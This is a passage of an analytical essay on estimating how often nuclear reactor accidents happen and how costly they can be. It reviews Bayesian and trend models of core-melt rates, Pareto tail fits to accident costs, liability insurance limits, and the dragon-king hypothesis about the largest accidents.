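Lelieveld and colleagues point out that the Chernobyl accident began with a power surge, whereas a typical core melt begins with a loss of cooling, and that the reactor type is now considered obsolete. Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow the neutrons enough to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. In most other power reactors, water does both jobs, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away. In an RBMK, the water mainly absorbed neutrons. When it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer of them while the graphite kept slowing them, so the reaction sped up and could boil still more water.

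The control rods made this worse. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. Engineers had seen this effect in tests at another RBMK in 1983. The rods also took about 18 seconds to insert fully. The reactor had no full containment building.

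On 25 April 1986, the operators began to lower the reactor's power to test whether the turbine, while slowing down after a power cut, could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The grid controller asked for more electricity, which delayed the test until the night. The reactor's power then dropped almost to zero, and xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to compensate, but could raise the heat output to only 200 megawatts, although the test plan called for at least 700.

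They started the test anyway, at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April. The water flowed more slowly, and more of it boiled. After about 36 seconds, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods began to descend, graphite end first. Within seconds, the power rose far above its normal maximum and explosions tore the reactor apart. The fire that followed burned for ten days.

No water-moderated reactor could have failed the way Chernobyl did. A forecast of accidents at water-moderated reactors can therefore exclude Chernobyl, provided it also excludes the operating time of all RBMKs. The average rate for the world's commercial fleet has to include Chernobyl, because it was part of that fleet. A few modified RBMKs still run in Russia.

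However, assuming that an accident elsewhere has no bearing on one's own reactors is risky. Raju quotes a January 2011 claim by the World Nuclear Association that even a severe melt with a breached containment could not cause a major radiological disaster at any Western-designed reactor. After Fukushima, the association conceded that this "did not apply to all" of them. One could also exclude Three Mile Island because operators now get better training, and Fukushima because its site was too low. Excluding each accident once its cause has been fixed would always leave a record with no accidents.

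### Raju's case against the lowest calculated figures

Reactor vendors have published core damage frequencies far below any of these rates. Raju lists 7.1 per 10 million reactor-years for Areva's EPR reactor and 5.1 per 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Indian officials gave 1 per 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. If the Kudankulam rate had applied to the whole fleet, the expected number of core damage accidents by the end of 2012 would have been 0.0015.

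Raju uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable such low rates are, given the record. He treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability density of the rate r is then proportional to rⁿe^(−rT). When r₀T is small, the probability that the true rate is below r₀ is approximately

(r₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For the Kudankulam figure and eight accidents, this probability is about 1 in 10³¹. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it to 4 in 10²⁴. The exact values mean little because they depend on the prior and on the assumption of independence. But even with no prior and only three accidents, the chance of that many at the Kudankulam rate would be about 6 in 10 billion.

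This rules out the vendors' figures only as averages for the past fleet. The vendors gave them for new designs, and no reactor of those designs had started up by the end of 2012. To address this, Raju uses a model in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. Under this model, the probability that the fleet's current rate is as low as one of the vendors' figures rises, but only to about 1 in 100 billion at most.

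This reply is weaker than the number makes it seem, because Raju's model limits the total improvement to a factor of 50. If the rate averaged 5.2 per 10,000 over the whole period, a fifty-fold exponential decline would end at about 0.4 per 10,000. That is still some 60 times the EPR figure, so the result follows largely from the limit he chose. The model also describes the average reactor running in 2012, when most reactors were decades old.

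His argument works better as a reason to distrust the method behind the figures, and the fair test of that method is to look at risk assessments of reactors that actually ran. If the average rate was 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,551 reactor-years was 34%. At 1 in 20,000, the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study, it was about 9%, and at 1 in 100,000 it was about 0.1%. The record therefore gives no strong reason to reject the Reactor Safety Study's estimate as a world average, although it rules out rates of 1 in 100,000 or less.

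Lévêque considers several explanations for the gap between calculated and observed rates. One is bad luck, which could plausibly explain a twofold or threefold gap but not a hundredfold one. He also mentions the argument that the observed rate lies within the range experts gave for the Surry plant, which had an upper limit of 1.3 per 10,000 reactor-years. But he mistakenly converts that limit to one accident in 769 reactor-years, when it is one in about 7,700, so his observed rate of one in 1,300 is well above the range.

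Missing hazards are a better explanation. The French utility EDF's estimate from the late 1980s, 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, left out earthquakes and floods, so it isn't comparable with a record that includes floods. Lévêque adds that safety assessments generally assume power will return within 24 hours, while Fukushima Daiichi was without it for 11 days. Missing hazards don't explain the very low figures for the EPR and the AP1000, which according to Raju do include external hazards.

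Like the Union of Concerned Scientists, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) object in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* that risk assessments assume perfect compliance with safety rules. Duffey (2024), in *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, uses data on severe power losses at nuclear and other facilities, rather than the count of melts or the usual failure rates, to estimate how often a long loss of power and cooling would damage a core. His order-of-magnitude estimate is 2 to 200 times the figures in recent licence applications. Its accuracy depends on whether recovery from blackouts elsewhere is a good guide to recovery at a reactor.

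Raju also thinks the vendors' behaviour is inconsistent with their figures. India caps compensation at about 25 billion rupees per accident. At 1 accident in 10 million reactor-years, covering the full amount would cost an expected 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, which is trivial. Yet suppliers resisted a law that would have made them liable for part of it. This suggests that they would not risk much money on the calculated frequency being right. But a company may also refuse to accept a very small chance of a ruinous loss, especially if, as Raju notes, a later government might ignore the cap.

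### Treating the calculation as a prior

There is no need to choose between the calculation and the record. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use a risk assessment as the prior and then update it with the accidents. They express the prior as a accidents in b reactor-years. After k further accidents in T reactor-years, the expected rate is

(a + k) / (b + T)

A prior of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, combined with three accidents in 20,551, gives 4/30,551, or 1.3 per 10,000. With a prior of one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the result is 0.3 per 10,000. The second prior has much more influence because it is weighted as if it came from 100,000 reactor-years of operation, about five times what the world has accumulated. An engineer who is less sure of the calculation behind the prior should reduce its accidents and reactor-years by the same factor, which gives the actual record more weight.

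### Has the rate fallen?

All the estimates so far assume a constant rate or allow for change only through a prior. Rose and Sweeting tested whether accidents became less frequent as the industry gained experience. Four core melts were too few for this, so they included lesser accidents and assumed that the rate after N reactor-years of worldwide experience is

rate = α e^(−βN)

If β is zero, the industry has learned nothing, and if β is positive, the rate has fallen.

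They fitted the model to two lists. The first, from the *Guardian* newspaper, contained 16 events of level 2 or above at power plants. The estimate of β was 1.6 per 100,000 reactor-years, with a standard error of 5.5, so it did not differ significantly from zero. But the test was weak, because the 95% interval for β ranged from a sixfold improvement by 2010 to a fourfold deterioration.

The second list, by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, had nearly a hundred accidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. In it, Rose and Sweeting did find a decline, from 10 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. They call this a small gain for a 150-fold increase in experience. Reporting may have distorted the result, since the accident rate in the list is about four times as high for the United States as for other countries. Core melts also may not have become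 rarer at the same pace as accidents costing $50,000. Near misses are better evidence on that question because more had already gone wrong in them.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted only core melts and compared four models. These included a constant rate, a version with a prior, and a rate that falls by a fixed percentage each year, which they estimated at about 11%. Much of this decline comes from early accidents at experimental reactors, which happened when the world had very few reactors of any kind.

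Their preferred model lets the rate drift up or down. It keeps running totals of accidents and reactor-years, as in the formula with a and b, but multiplies the old totals by a number ω between 0 and 1 before adding each new year, so older evidence gradually loses weight. If ω is 1, old evidence keeps its full weight and the rate is constant. They estimated ω at 0.81, significantly below 1. At that value, an accident loses half its weight in between three and four years, and by 2011 Chernobyl had less than 1% of the weight of a new accident.

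The four models give very different rates for the same ten accidents:

| Model | Rate in 2010, per 10,000 reactor-years | Rate in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Constant rate with a prior of 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Steady decline | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Drifting rate | 0.4 | 19.5 |

Fukushima raised the drifting model's estimated melt rate to 44 times its previous value, although the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten. The jump is so large because by 2010 all the earlier melts together counted for only about 2% of one accident, while Fukushima counted in full. For the 433 reactors then running, the new rate implied almost one melt a year, but none has occurred since. The estimate would have fallen quickly in years without a melt, but a method whose results change this much after one accident isn't a reliable guide to the present risk.

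*How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), the published version of Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's study, compares three definitions of an accident. They reject the assumption that accidents are independent when they include less serious accidents as well as the major disasters. Accidents lead regulators to change the rules, so some dependence is to be expected. But the models' estimates for 2010 differ by a factor of more than 60, far more than the uncertainty in the past average. The past average is therefore much better known than the current rate.

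### From the fleet to a single plant

Even the average is easy to misuse. In a June 2011 French newspaper article described by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, an engineer and an economist called a nuclear accident in the European Union within thirty years a certainty. They divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied by 143 reactors and 30 years, which gives 1.2. This is the expected number of accidents, not a probability. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. The calculation also assumes that European reactors are as dangerous as the world average.

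Rose and Sweeting make a more careful forecast of 2.99 core melt accidents in 25 years for 443 reactors, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 7.7. The interval is for the expected number of accidents, and the actual number would vary more. The chance of no accident would be 5% at their central rate and 44% at the lower limit.

Raju shows how to adapt the average to one country. Suppose its reactors have κ times the accident rate of reactors elsewhere. One can then treat all the world's accidents as having happened in

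T(country) + T(elsewhere)/κ

reactor-years. By the end of 2012, France had 1,874 reactor-years and the rest of the world 13,373. If French reactors are twice as safe, κ is 0.5 and the total comes to 28,620. The five accidents that Raju classes as large releases then imply a French rate of 1.7 per 10,000, compared with 3.3 for the world. Almost the whole adjustment comes from κ, which Raju chose only as an example. He suggests estimating it from minor incidents, but countries differ in how openly they report these.

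A country's own record does little to narrow the estimate. India's plants had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident, a record Indian officials called "impeccable", but the rule of three still allows a rate as high as 76 per 10,000 reactor-years. For a single reactor that has run for forty years without a core melt, the upper limit is 7.5% a year. Any useful limit for one plant has to come from knowledge of its design and site, or from the assumption that it resembles the rest of the fleet.

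The count also sets no limit on how bad a melt can be, since Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each add one to it. Lelieveld and colleagues list releases of iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer, of less than 0.0007 petabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) for Three Mile Island and 1,760 for Chernobyl. Chernobyl's release was therefore at least 2.5 million times as large.

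## Fitting a distribution to accident costs

Estimating how bad accidents can be requires a measure of severity and many more events than a handful of core melts. Severity is usually measured in money, because even an accident that melts no fuel has a cost. With enough recorded costs, analysts can fit a distribution to them and use it to estimate the probability of losses larger than any so far, as Dutch statisticians did with high tides.

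Much of this work began with the list by Benjamin Sovacool that Rose and Sweeting also used. Sovacool searched archives, newspapers, magazines and press wire reports for events at nuclear facilities and estimated the cost of each, including damaged property and lost production. By 2011 the list contained 102 accidents, from the Soviet disaster at Kyshtym in 1957 to Fukushima. Sornette and colleagues, who used a version with 99 events, call the list a best effort that is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. The list also mixes power reactors with other nuclear facilities.

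### A compound Poisson model

In *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, Hofert and Wüthrich (2013) used the list to check the results of probabilistic risk assessments. They dropped all losses below $20 million because small losses seemed to be reported arbitrarily. More than half of the dropped losses came from the United States, and in one typical case, a maintenance worker fell through an unmarked manhole. That left 61 losses, all measured in 2010 dollars.

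Their model is a compound Poisson process, a standard tool of insurance mathematics that treats the number of accidents and their size separately. In a year with w reactors, the number of accidents M follows a Poisson distribution with mean λw, where λ is the rate per reactor-year. Each accident then draws its cost Y from the same distribution, independently of the others, and the total loss for the year is

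S = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_M

The model assumes that the cost of one accident doesn't affect the cost of the next, and that accidents aren't unusually expensive in years with many of them. Hofert and Wüthrich found no correlations that contradicted this, although with 61 losses they could have detected only fairly strong ones.

They estimated the rate λ at 0.36% per reactor-year from the data since 1970 and 0.28% from the data since 1988. When they let the rate fall exponentially, the best estimate was a decline of 1.4% a year, but with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and they saw no decline after 1988. They settled on a constant 0.29%, about twelve times the rate of core melts. At that rate, the 443 reactors of 2012 would have about 1.3 such accidents a year.

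The regional rates suggest that the list is incomplete. America (grouped with Africa) and Asia each had an accident rate of about 0.41% per reactor-year, compared with 0.12% in Western Europe. All the Asian accidents had happened in India or Japan, which Hofert and Wüthrich found surprising. If the list omits cheap accidents more often than expensive ones, it understates how often accidents happen and overstates their typical cost. These errors roughly cancel in the rate of large losses, but the slope of the curve, which the extrapolation depends on, will still be wrong.

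### The Hill estimator

Hofert and Wüthrich plotted the share of accidents that cost more than y against y, with both axes logarithmic. The 61 points formed a fairly straight line, which suggests a Pareto distribution:

P(Y > y) = (y/u)^(−α), for y above u = $20 million

The line's slope is −α, so the task is to estimate the tail index α. Taking logarithms makes this easy. The chance that ln(Y/u) exceeds t is the chance that Y exceeds u·eᵗ, which is e^(−αt). The logarithm of a Pareto loss therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, and one can estimate α by averaging the logarithms and inverting:

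α ≈ n / (ln(y₁/u) + … + ln(yₙ/u))

This is also the maximum likelihood estimate. For the 61 losses it gives 0.564.

The Hill estimator applies the same formula to only the k largest losses, with the smallest of them as the threshold u. The analyst calculates the estimate for every k and looks for a range of k in which it stays roughly level. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) mentions a rule of thumb that k should be 1% to 5% of the sample. That works for thousands of insurance claims, but with 102 accidents it leaves at most five losses to estimate from.

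Most of the estimates in Hofert and Wüthrich's plot lay between 0.6 and 0.7, the range later papers usually quote. But the plot also showed that the 42 smallest of the 61 losses followed a flatter line than the 19 largest, so Hofert and Wüthrich fitted the 19 separately. They also tried the peaks-over-threshold method, which fits the generalized Pareto distribution used for the Dutch sea dikes.

| Method | Losses used | α | Standard error |
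|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | all 61 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Line through the log-log plot | all 61 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Peaks over threshold | all 61 | 0.73 | not given |
| Line through the log-log plot | 19 largest | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Hill | 19 largest | 0.78 | not given |
| Maximum likelihood | 19 largest | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The standard errors for the fitted lines are much too small because the usual regression formula treats the points on a ranked plot as independent, but neighbouring points depend on each other.

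Every estimate is below 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite, but a finite mean is still possible. With all 61 losses, the 95% interval for the maximum likelihood estimate runs from about 0.42 to 0.71. This interval excludes 1, but it is valid only if a single power law describes every loss from $20 million upwards, and the break suggests that none does. With the 19 largest losses, the interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.16, which includes values that give a finite mean.

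The value of α remains uncertain even with more data. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) analyses a later list of 216 events and estimates α at between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the threshold. It still concludes that the mean is very likely infinite.

### How little Fukushima affects the slope

Hofert and Wüthrich wrote soon after the Fukushima accident and used a first estimate of its cost, $28 billion. A later estimate is $166 billion. A sixfold increase in the largest loss on record could change the fitted tail a great deal.

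A higher cost for Fukushima barely changes the estimate of α. With 61 losses and α = 0.564, the logarithms in the formula must add up to 61/0.564, or about 108.2. Raising Fukushima's cost from $28 billion to $166 billion adds ln(166/28), or 1.78, to that sum. The new estimate is 61/109.9, or 0.555, a drop of about an eighth of the standard error. Even if the accident had cost $10 trillion, the estimate would fall only to about 0.535.

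The average loss, by contrast, rises by about $2.3 billion, because the same correction adds $138 billion to the total of the 61 losses.

Fukushima has so little influence on α because it is only one of 61 losses, and each loss enters the formula through its logarithm. Much smaller accidents therefore determine the slope of the tail. This makes the estimate stable, but it is not evidence that the line continues to $100 billion or $1 trillion. Extending the line that far assumes that the same process produces a $50 million repair and a $100 billion disaster. Fukushima has more influence when α is estimated from only the 19 largest losses, and the same correction lowers that estimate from 0.79 to about 0.73.

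### From the fit to yearly probabilities

For their final model, Hofert and Wüthrich put the break at $150 million, with 66% of losses below it. Above it they used a Pareto tail with α = 0.78. The yearly chance that an average reactor causes a loss above $10 billion is then the accident rate, times the share of losses above $150 million, times the chance that such a loss exceeds $10 billion:

0.0029 × 0.34 × (10,000/150)^(−0.78) ≈ 0.000037

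Hofert and Wüthrich give this as about 3 in 100,000. For all 443 reactors together, they estimate a 1% chance per year that losses exceed $20 billion.

They give no uncertainty ranges for these results. The table shows how much the results depend on α if everything else in the model stays the same. The outer columns use the ends of the 95% interval for α from the 19 largest losses.

| Loss above | α = 0.41 | α = 0.78 | α = 1.16 |
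|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 450 | 220 | 110 |
| $10 billion | 180 | 37 | 8 |
| $100 billion | 69 | 6 | 0.5 |
| $1 trillion | 27 | 1 | 0.04 |

*(Accidents per million reactor-years)*

The estimates differ by a factor of four at $1 billion, where there are data, and by a factor of more than 700 at $1 trillion, beyond the data. The Dutch estimates also diverge beyond the data, but a tide gauge record with a thousand high tides above the threshold constrains ξ far more tightly than 19 accidents constrain α.

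Hofert and Wüthrich compare their curve with a 1998 risk assessment of the Swiss plant at Mühleberg. That assessment put the chance of a loss above $10 billion at 1 in 10 million per year, and their estimate is about 300 times higher. Even the lowest value in the table for such a loss, 8 per million, is 80 times the Swiss figure, so uncertainty about α does not explain the gap.

The Swiss assessment and Hofert and Wüthrich's model disagree mainly about how often losses exceed $1 billion. The assessment gave a chance of 1 in a million, and the model gives about 220 in a million. The ratio between the two estimates grows by less than a factor of two from $1 billion to $10 billion, so a heavier tail does not explain most of the gap either.

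Part of that gap is legitimate, because Hofert and Wüthrich's figure describes an average reactor in the world fleet, and they say that a particular plant may differ a lot. An analyst in Bern could reasonably expect Mühleberg to be safer than average, but neither calculation can show that it was 200 times safer.

### Sornette's comparison with the Rasmussen curve

Sornette and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s. They found a power law with α of about 0.7 ± 0.1 and no sign of a cutoff at high losses, whereas the safety study's curve falls quickly beyond $1 billion. They concluded that the safety study understated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by about two orders of magnitude.

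They say that later studies broadly confirmed the Rasmussen curve, but checking a fifty-year-old calculation tests present ones only indirectly. The two curves also cover different costs. The Reactor Safety Study estimated damage to other people's property, while Sovacool's costs include repairs and lost output at the plant. The Three Mile Island accident wrecked a reactor, but insurers paid only about $71 million for public claims and litigation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. An accident can therefore appear in the record as a billion-dollar loss without contradicting a calculation of off-site damage. This objection does not apply to Chernobyl or Fukushima.

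Sornette and colleagues also looked for change over time. The list averages 0.55 events a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year after Chernobyl. The distribution of losses did not differ significantly between the three periods. They infer that the industry has become better at preventing accidents but not at limiting them once they start.

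This result would be important because it would mean that severe accidents become rarer only as fast as small ones do, but the evidence for it is thin. In a second test, Hofert and Wüthrich divided the events into groups of 25. If α is 0.7, the standard error of an estimate from one group is at least 0.14, so a real change from 0.7 to 0.9 could easily go unnoticed. The event counts are also uncertain because American reporting may have increased after Three Mile Island, as Hofert and Wüthrich suspect.

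To explain the gap between calculation and record, Sornette and colleagues propose a simple model of an accident as a cascade. At each stage, the accident continues with probability β, and continuing multiplies the further damage by a factor Λ. The chance of reaching stage n is βⁿ, and the damage by then is roughly proportional to Λⁿ. If x = Λⁿ, then n = ln x / ln Λ, and the chance of damage above x is about

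β^(ln x / ln Λ) = x^(−α), with α = −ln β / ln Λ

The model thus produces a power law even though no single stage is extreme. Fitting it to the Rasmussen curve gives β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, so α is about 2.2. Fitting it to the accident record gives β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, so α is about 0.5. In this model, slightly underestimating how often an accident gets worse, and by how much, is enough to make an infinite mean look finite.

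The model is a useful warning about multiplying probabilities in a chain, but it does not measure how accidents develop, because the slope of the tail depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. A cascade with β = 0.5 and Λ = 3.6 has the same α as the one fitted to the record, but it has so few stages that the same error in α would require much larger mistakes at each stage.

### What an infinite mean implies

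As with the Dutch limit on death tolls, the expected loss is finite only if the exceedance curve falls fast enough. If the curve falls as x^(−α), each tenfold range of losses adds 10^(1−α) times as much to the expected loss as the range below it. With α = 0.7, each range adds about twice as much as the one below it, so the expected loss is infinite.

The St Petersburg paradox, an old gambling puzzle, illustrates this. A casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each possible payout adds one dollar to the expected payout (2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ), which is therefore infinite. Yet few people would pay more than $20 to play, as Chen and Wang note. If the casino can pay at most about $1 million (2²⁰ dollars), the expected payout is only $21, and with a limit of about $1 billion it is $31. The expected payout is now finite, but it depends on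 the limit, which can't be determined from past games.

Losses from reactor accidents must have a limit too, since the amount of radioactive material in a plant is finite and so is the wealth it can damage. The mean depends more strongly on the limit than in the coin game, because α appears to be below 1. With α = 0.7, raising a high limit tenfold roughly doubles the mean, and about half of the mean comes from losses between a tenth of the limit and the limit itself, where there are hardly any data.

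Chen and Wang defend using models with an infinite mean, even though real losses are limited, because such models often fit the data better and putting a bound on them can give varying or misleading results. Under such a model, the average of a sample is always finite but does not converge as the sample grows. With α = 0.7, a record with ten times as many accidents would typically have an average loss 2.7 times as high. The average of a short record is therefore usually too low, and it stays unreliable until the record includes losses near the upper limit on losses.

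*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes in a footnote that no record can prove that the mean is infinite. A power law capped at $10 trillion could have produced the same 61 losses as one with no cap. In practice, the fit means that the accident record does not determine the expected loss.

Pooling risks can also make large payments more likely for each insurer when the mean loss is infinite. Suppose ten insurers that each cover one reactor agree instead to pay a tenth of every loss. An insurer's share then exceeds a large amount x only if some loss exceeds 10x. With a Pareto tail, each reactor is 10^(−α) times as likely to cause a loss above 10x as one above x, but any of the ten reactors could now trigger the payment. Pooling therefore multiplies each insurer's chance of a large payment by about 10^(1−α). The chance falls to a tenth if α = 2, but doubles if α =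 0.7 (an infinite mean). A cap on losses restores the benefit of pooling for payments close to the cap, since a tenth of a capped loss can't exceed a tenth of the cap.

### Insurance with and without a limit

Hofert and Wüthrich conclude that no finite premium can pay for unlimited cover against nuclear accidents. This follows from the model, but it doesn't imply that nuclear accidents are uninsurable. Chen and Wang list tail indices of about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Insurers sell cover for all of these, with limits on what they pay.

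The accident record is good enough to price a policy with a low limit, but not one with a very high limit. In Hofert and Wüthrich's model, a policy that covered the first $500 million of every loss would pay out an average of $0.4 million to $0.5 million per reactor-year for any α between 0.41 and 1.16. With a limit of $1 trillion, the average would vary from $1 million to $45 million over the same range of α.

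American law divides the risk at about this point. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065, limits what reactor owners must pay the public after an accident. Each site carries $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of companies. This is the most the pool offers, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. If claims exceed that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in this second layer, including a closed one at San Onofre in California.

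The two layers come to about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge on the second can raise the total to $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) puts the total at about $16.1 billion for 94 reactors. Owners pay into the second layer, which makes up most of the total, only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If damages exceed the limit, Congress decides whether to pay more and where the money should come from.

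Claims have never exceeded the first layer. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. At that price, the insurers would break even if they paid the full $500 million about once every 450 years per site, so the premium is weak evidence of how rare they think a severe accident is.

The Congressional Research Service compares the liability limit with the damages to the public from Fukushima, which have exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that an American accident with releases from three reactors at one site would have a limit of $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply to each reactor. If an accident at a single reactor caused the same damages as Fukushima, more than 80% of them would be above the limit. Reactors below 100 megawatts have a limit of $560 million. That limit would apply to a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors, even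 though together they would produce 462 megawatts.

Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy, because the owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money, and get it faster than through ordinary lawsuits. The size of the subsidy depends on the expected losses above $16 billion, which the accident record does not determine.

An operator with unlimited liability may still lack the money to pay for an accident. Germany, Switzerland and Japan hold their nuclear operators liable without limit, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the cover that operators must hold for a power plant as €2.5 billion, €1.2 billion and ¥120 billion respectively. After Fukushima, the Japanese government had to provide financial support.

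### A premium of 14 cents or 67 euros

The German Renewable Energy Federation, an industry association with an interest in the result, commissioned the insurance research company Versicherungsforen Leipzig to study what full cover would cost. The company finished the study three weeks after the Fukushima accident. In *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*, Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011) used earlier damage studies and their own assumptions to estimate the sum to be insured at €6,090 billion per disaster, more than thirty times the later estimate for Fukushima.

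They then calculated how much the premiums would add to the price of nuclear electricity. The increase would be €0.139 to €2.36 per kilowatt-hour if the insurer had 100 years to provide the money, and €3.96 to €67.3 if it had ten. The highest figure is nearly 500 times the lowest.

The range appears to come from how long the saving takes and how many reactors share a fund, not from disagreement about how likely a disaster is. The figures match a plan to save the whole €6,090 billion at 2% interest. Over 100 years, that takes €19.5 billion a year, which is the premium Günther and colleagues give for each plant. Over ten years, it takes about €556 billion a year, or 28.5 times as much, and the electricity prices rise by the same factor. The remaining factor of 17 is the number of German reactors in early 2011. The lower price in each pair fits a single fund shared by all 17, and the higher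 price fits a separate fund for each.

These prices don't depend on the probability of an accident. Günther and colleagues mention premiums of €0.01 to €305.83 a year that vary with the probability, but €305.83 is what the same savings plan requires over 1,000 years, a period they reject as unrealistic. More seriously, a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 may come in the first year, when the fund is almost empty and can't cover the loss as insurance is meant to.

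An ordinary premium starts from the expected payout, which is the yearly probability multiplied by the insured sum. For a disaster costing €6,090 billion with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, that is about €61 million a year. If the reactor produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, this adds about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 1 in 10,000, it adds nearly 8 cents. A real insurer would add a large margin for holding so much capital against a single event. But the expected cost reaches the lowest price in the study, 13.9 cents, only if such disasters happen about once in 5,500 reactor-years. That is about three quarters of the rate of core melts so far, and even the costliest of those have cost far less than €6,090 billion.

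## Are the largest nuclear accidents outliers? The dragon-king study

Didier Sornette, who studies extreme events at ETH Zurich, doubts that the same process produces small and very large nuclear accidents. He uses the term "dragon king" for an event that is too large to fit the distribution of smaller events because a different mechanism produced it. "King" refers to its size and "dragon" to its unusual origin. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, give the example of Paris, which is far larger than the power law for other French cities predicts.

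If large reactor accidents are small ones that kept growing, the many small accidents on record are evidence about the large ones. But if some large accidents are dragon kings, produced by a mechanism of their own, the theorems behind the generalized Pareto distribution no longer justify extrapolating from small accidents to large ones. That separate mechanism may, however, also give dragon kings their own warning signs.

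Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, looked for such events in a list of 174 accidents and incidents from 1946 to 2014, which extended Sovacool's earlier list. They counted each death as $6 million in the cost of an event.

The preprint and the journal version use different data. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) published the revised study under the same title. Its companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, counts 216 events, 104 of which cost at least $20 million. Some cost estimates also changed greatly. The preprint puts Chernobyl at $32 billion, while the later list puts it at $259 billion, according to Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, a University of Sussex news article.

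### Fewer events, but a heavier tail

In the preprint, the estimated current rate of events costing at least $20 million is 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one event a year across the 388 reactors counted as operating. This is close to Hofert and Wüthrich's estimate from the shorter list. Most of the decline since 1970 seems to have happened abruptly, around the time of Chernobyl. When separate trends are fitted before and after the accident, the rate drops from about 0.010 just before it to 0.004 just after, and neither trend is significant by itself. The published version gives a current rate of about 0.003.

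These rates include events at other facilities as well as reactors, so they are not quite reactor accident rates. Differences in reporting probably still affect them too. Since 1980, the rate in North America has been three times the rate in Western Europe.

The median cost also fell. In the preprint, the 44 events above $20 million before 1980 had a median cost of $283 million, compared with $77 million for the 59 after 1980. Wheatley and colleagues compared the two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. They found p = 0.015, meaning that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much only 1.5% of the time. With samples of this size, that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points.

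After 1980 the typical event cost less, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Before 1980 the probability of exceeding a given cost fell roughly exponentially as that cost increased. Costs after 1980 fit a Pareto distribution, and the estimate of its exponent α stays between 0.5 and 0.6 for any threshold from $20 million to $1 billion, with the preprint using 0.55.

The p-value overstates the evidence for a break, because Wheatley and colleagues chose 1980 after seeing the change in a plot. They also have an independent reason for that date, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which they suggest improved safety and increased reporting of small events. A change in the mix of facilities could also explain the break. Eleven of the fifteen costliest events in the preprint happened before 1980, and eight of those were at weapons, reprocessing or test sites, including five at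 Sellafield in Britain. The four later events were all at power reactors.

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* goes further and concludes that past reforms have "apparently spawned the prevalence of dragon kings". The two largest accidents don't support this. The reforms after Three Mile Island were mainly Western, and the Chernobyl reactor had a flawed Soviet design. Fukushima flooded because of decisions TEPCO made in the 1960s about the height of the site.

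### A gap in the radiation releases

The main test for dragon kings uses radiation rather than money. The geophysicist David Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, proposed measuring accidents as seismologists measure earthquakes:

M = log₁₀(20R)

Here R is the radioactivity released into the air, in terabecquerels. The scale converts each substance into the amount of iodine-131 that would be equally harmful, so one terabecquerel of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131. An increase of one in M means ten times the release. Smythe could estimate M for 33 events, 20 of them at Sellafield. The four largest were Chernobyl (8.0), Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima (7.5) and Kyshtym (7.3). The next largest was a 1957 fire at the Rocky Flats weapons plant (5.2), whose release was less than a hundredth of Kyshtym's.

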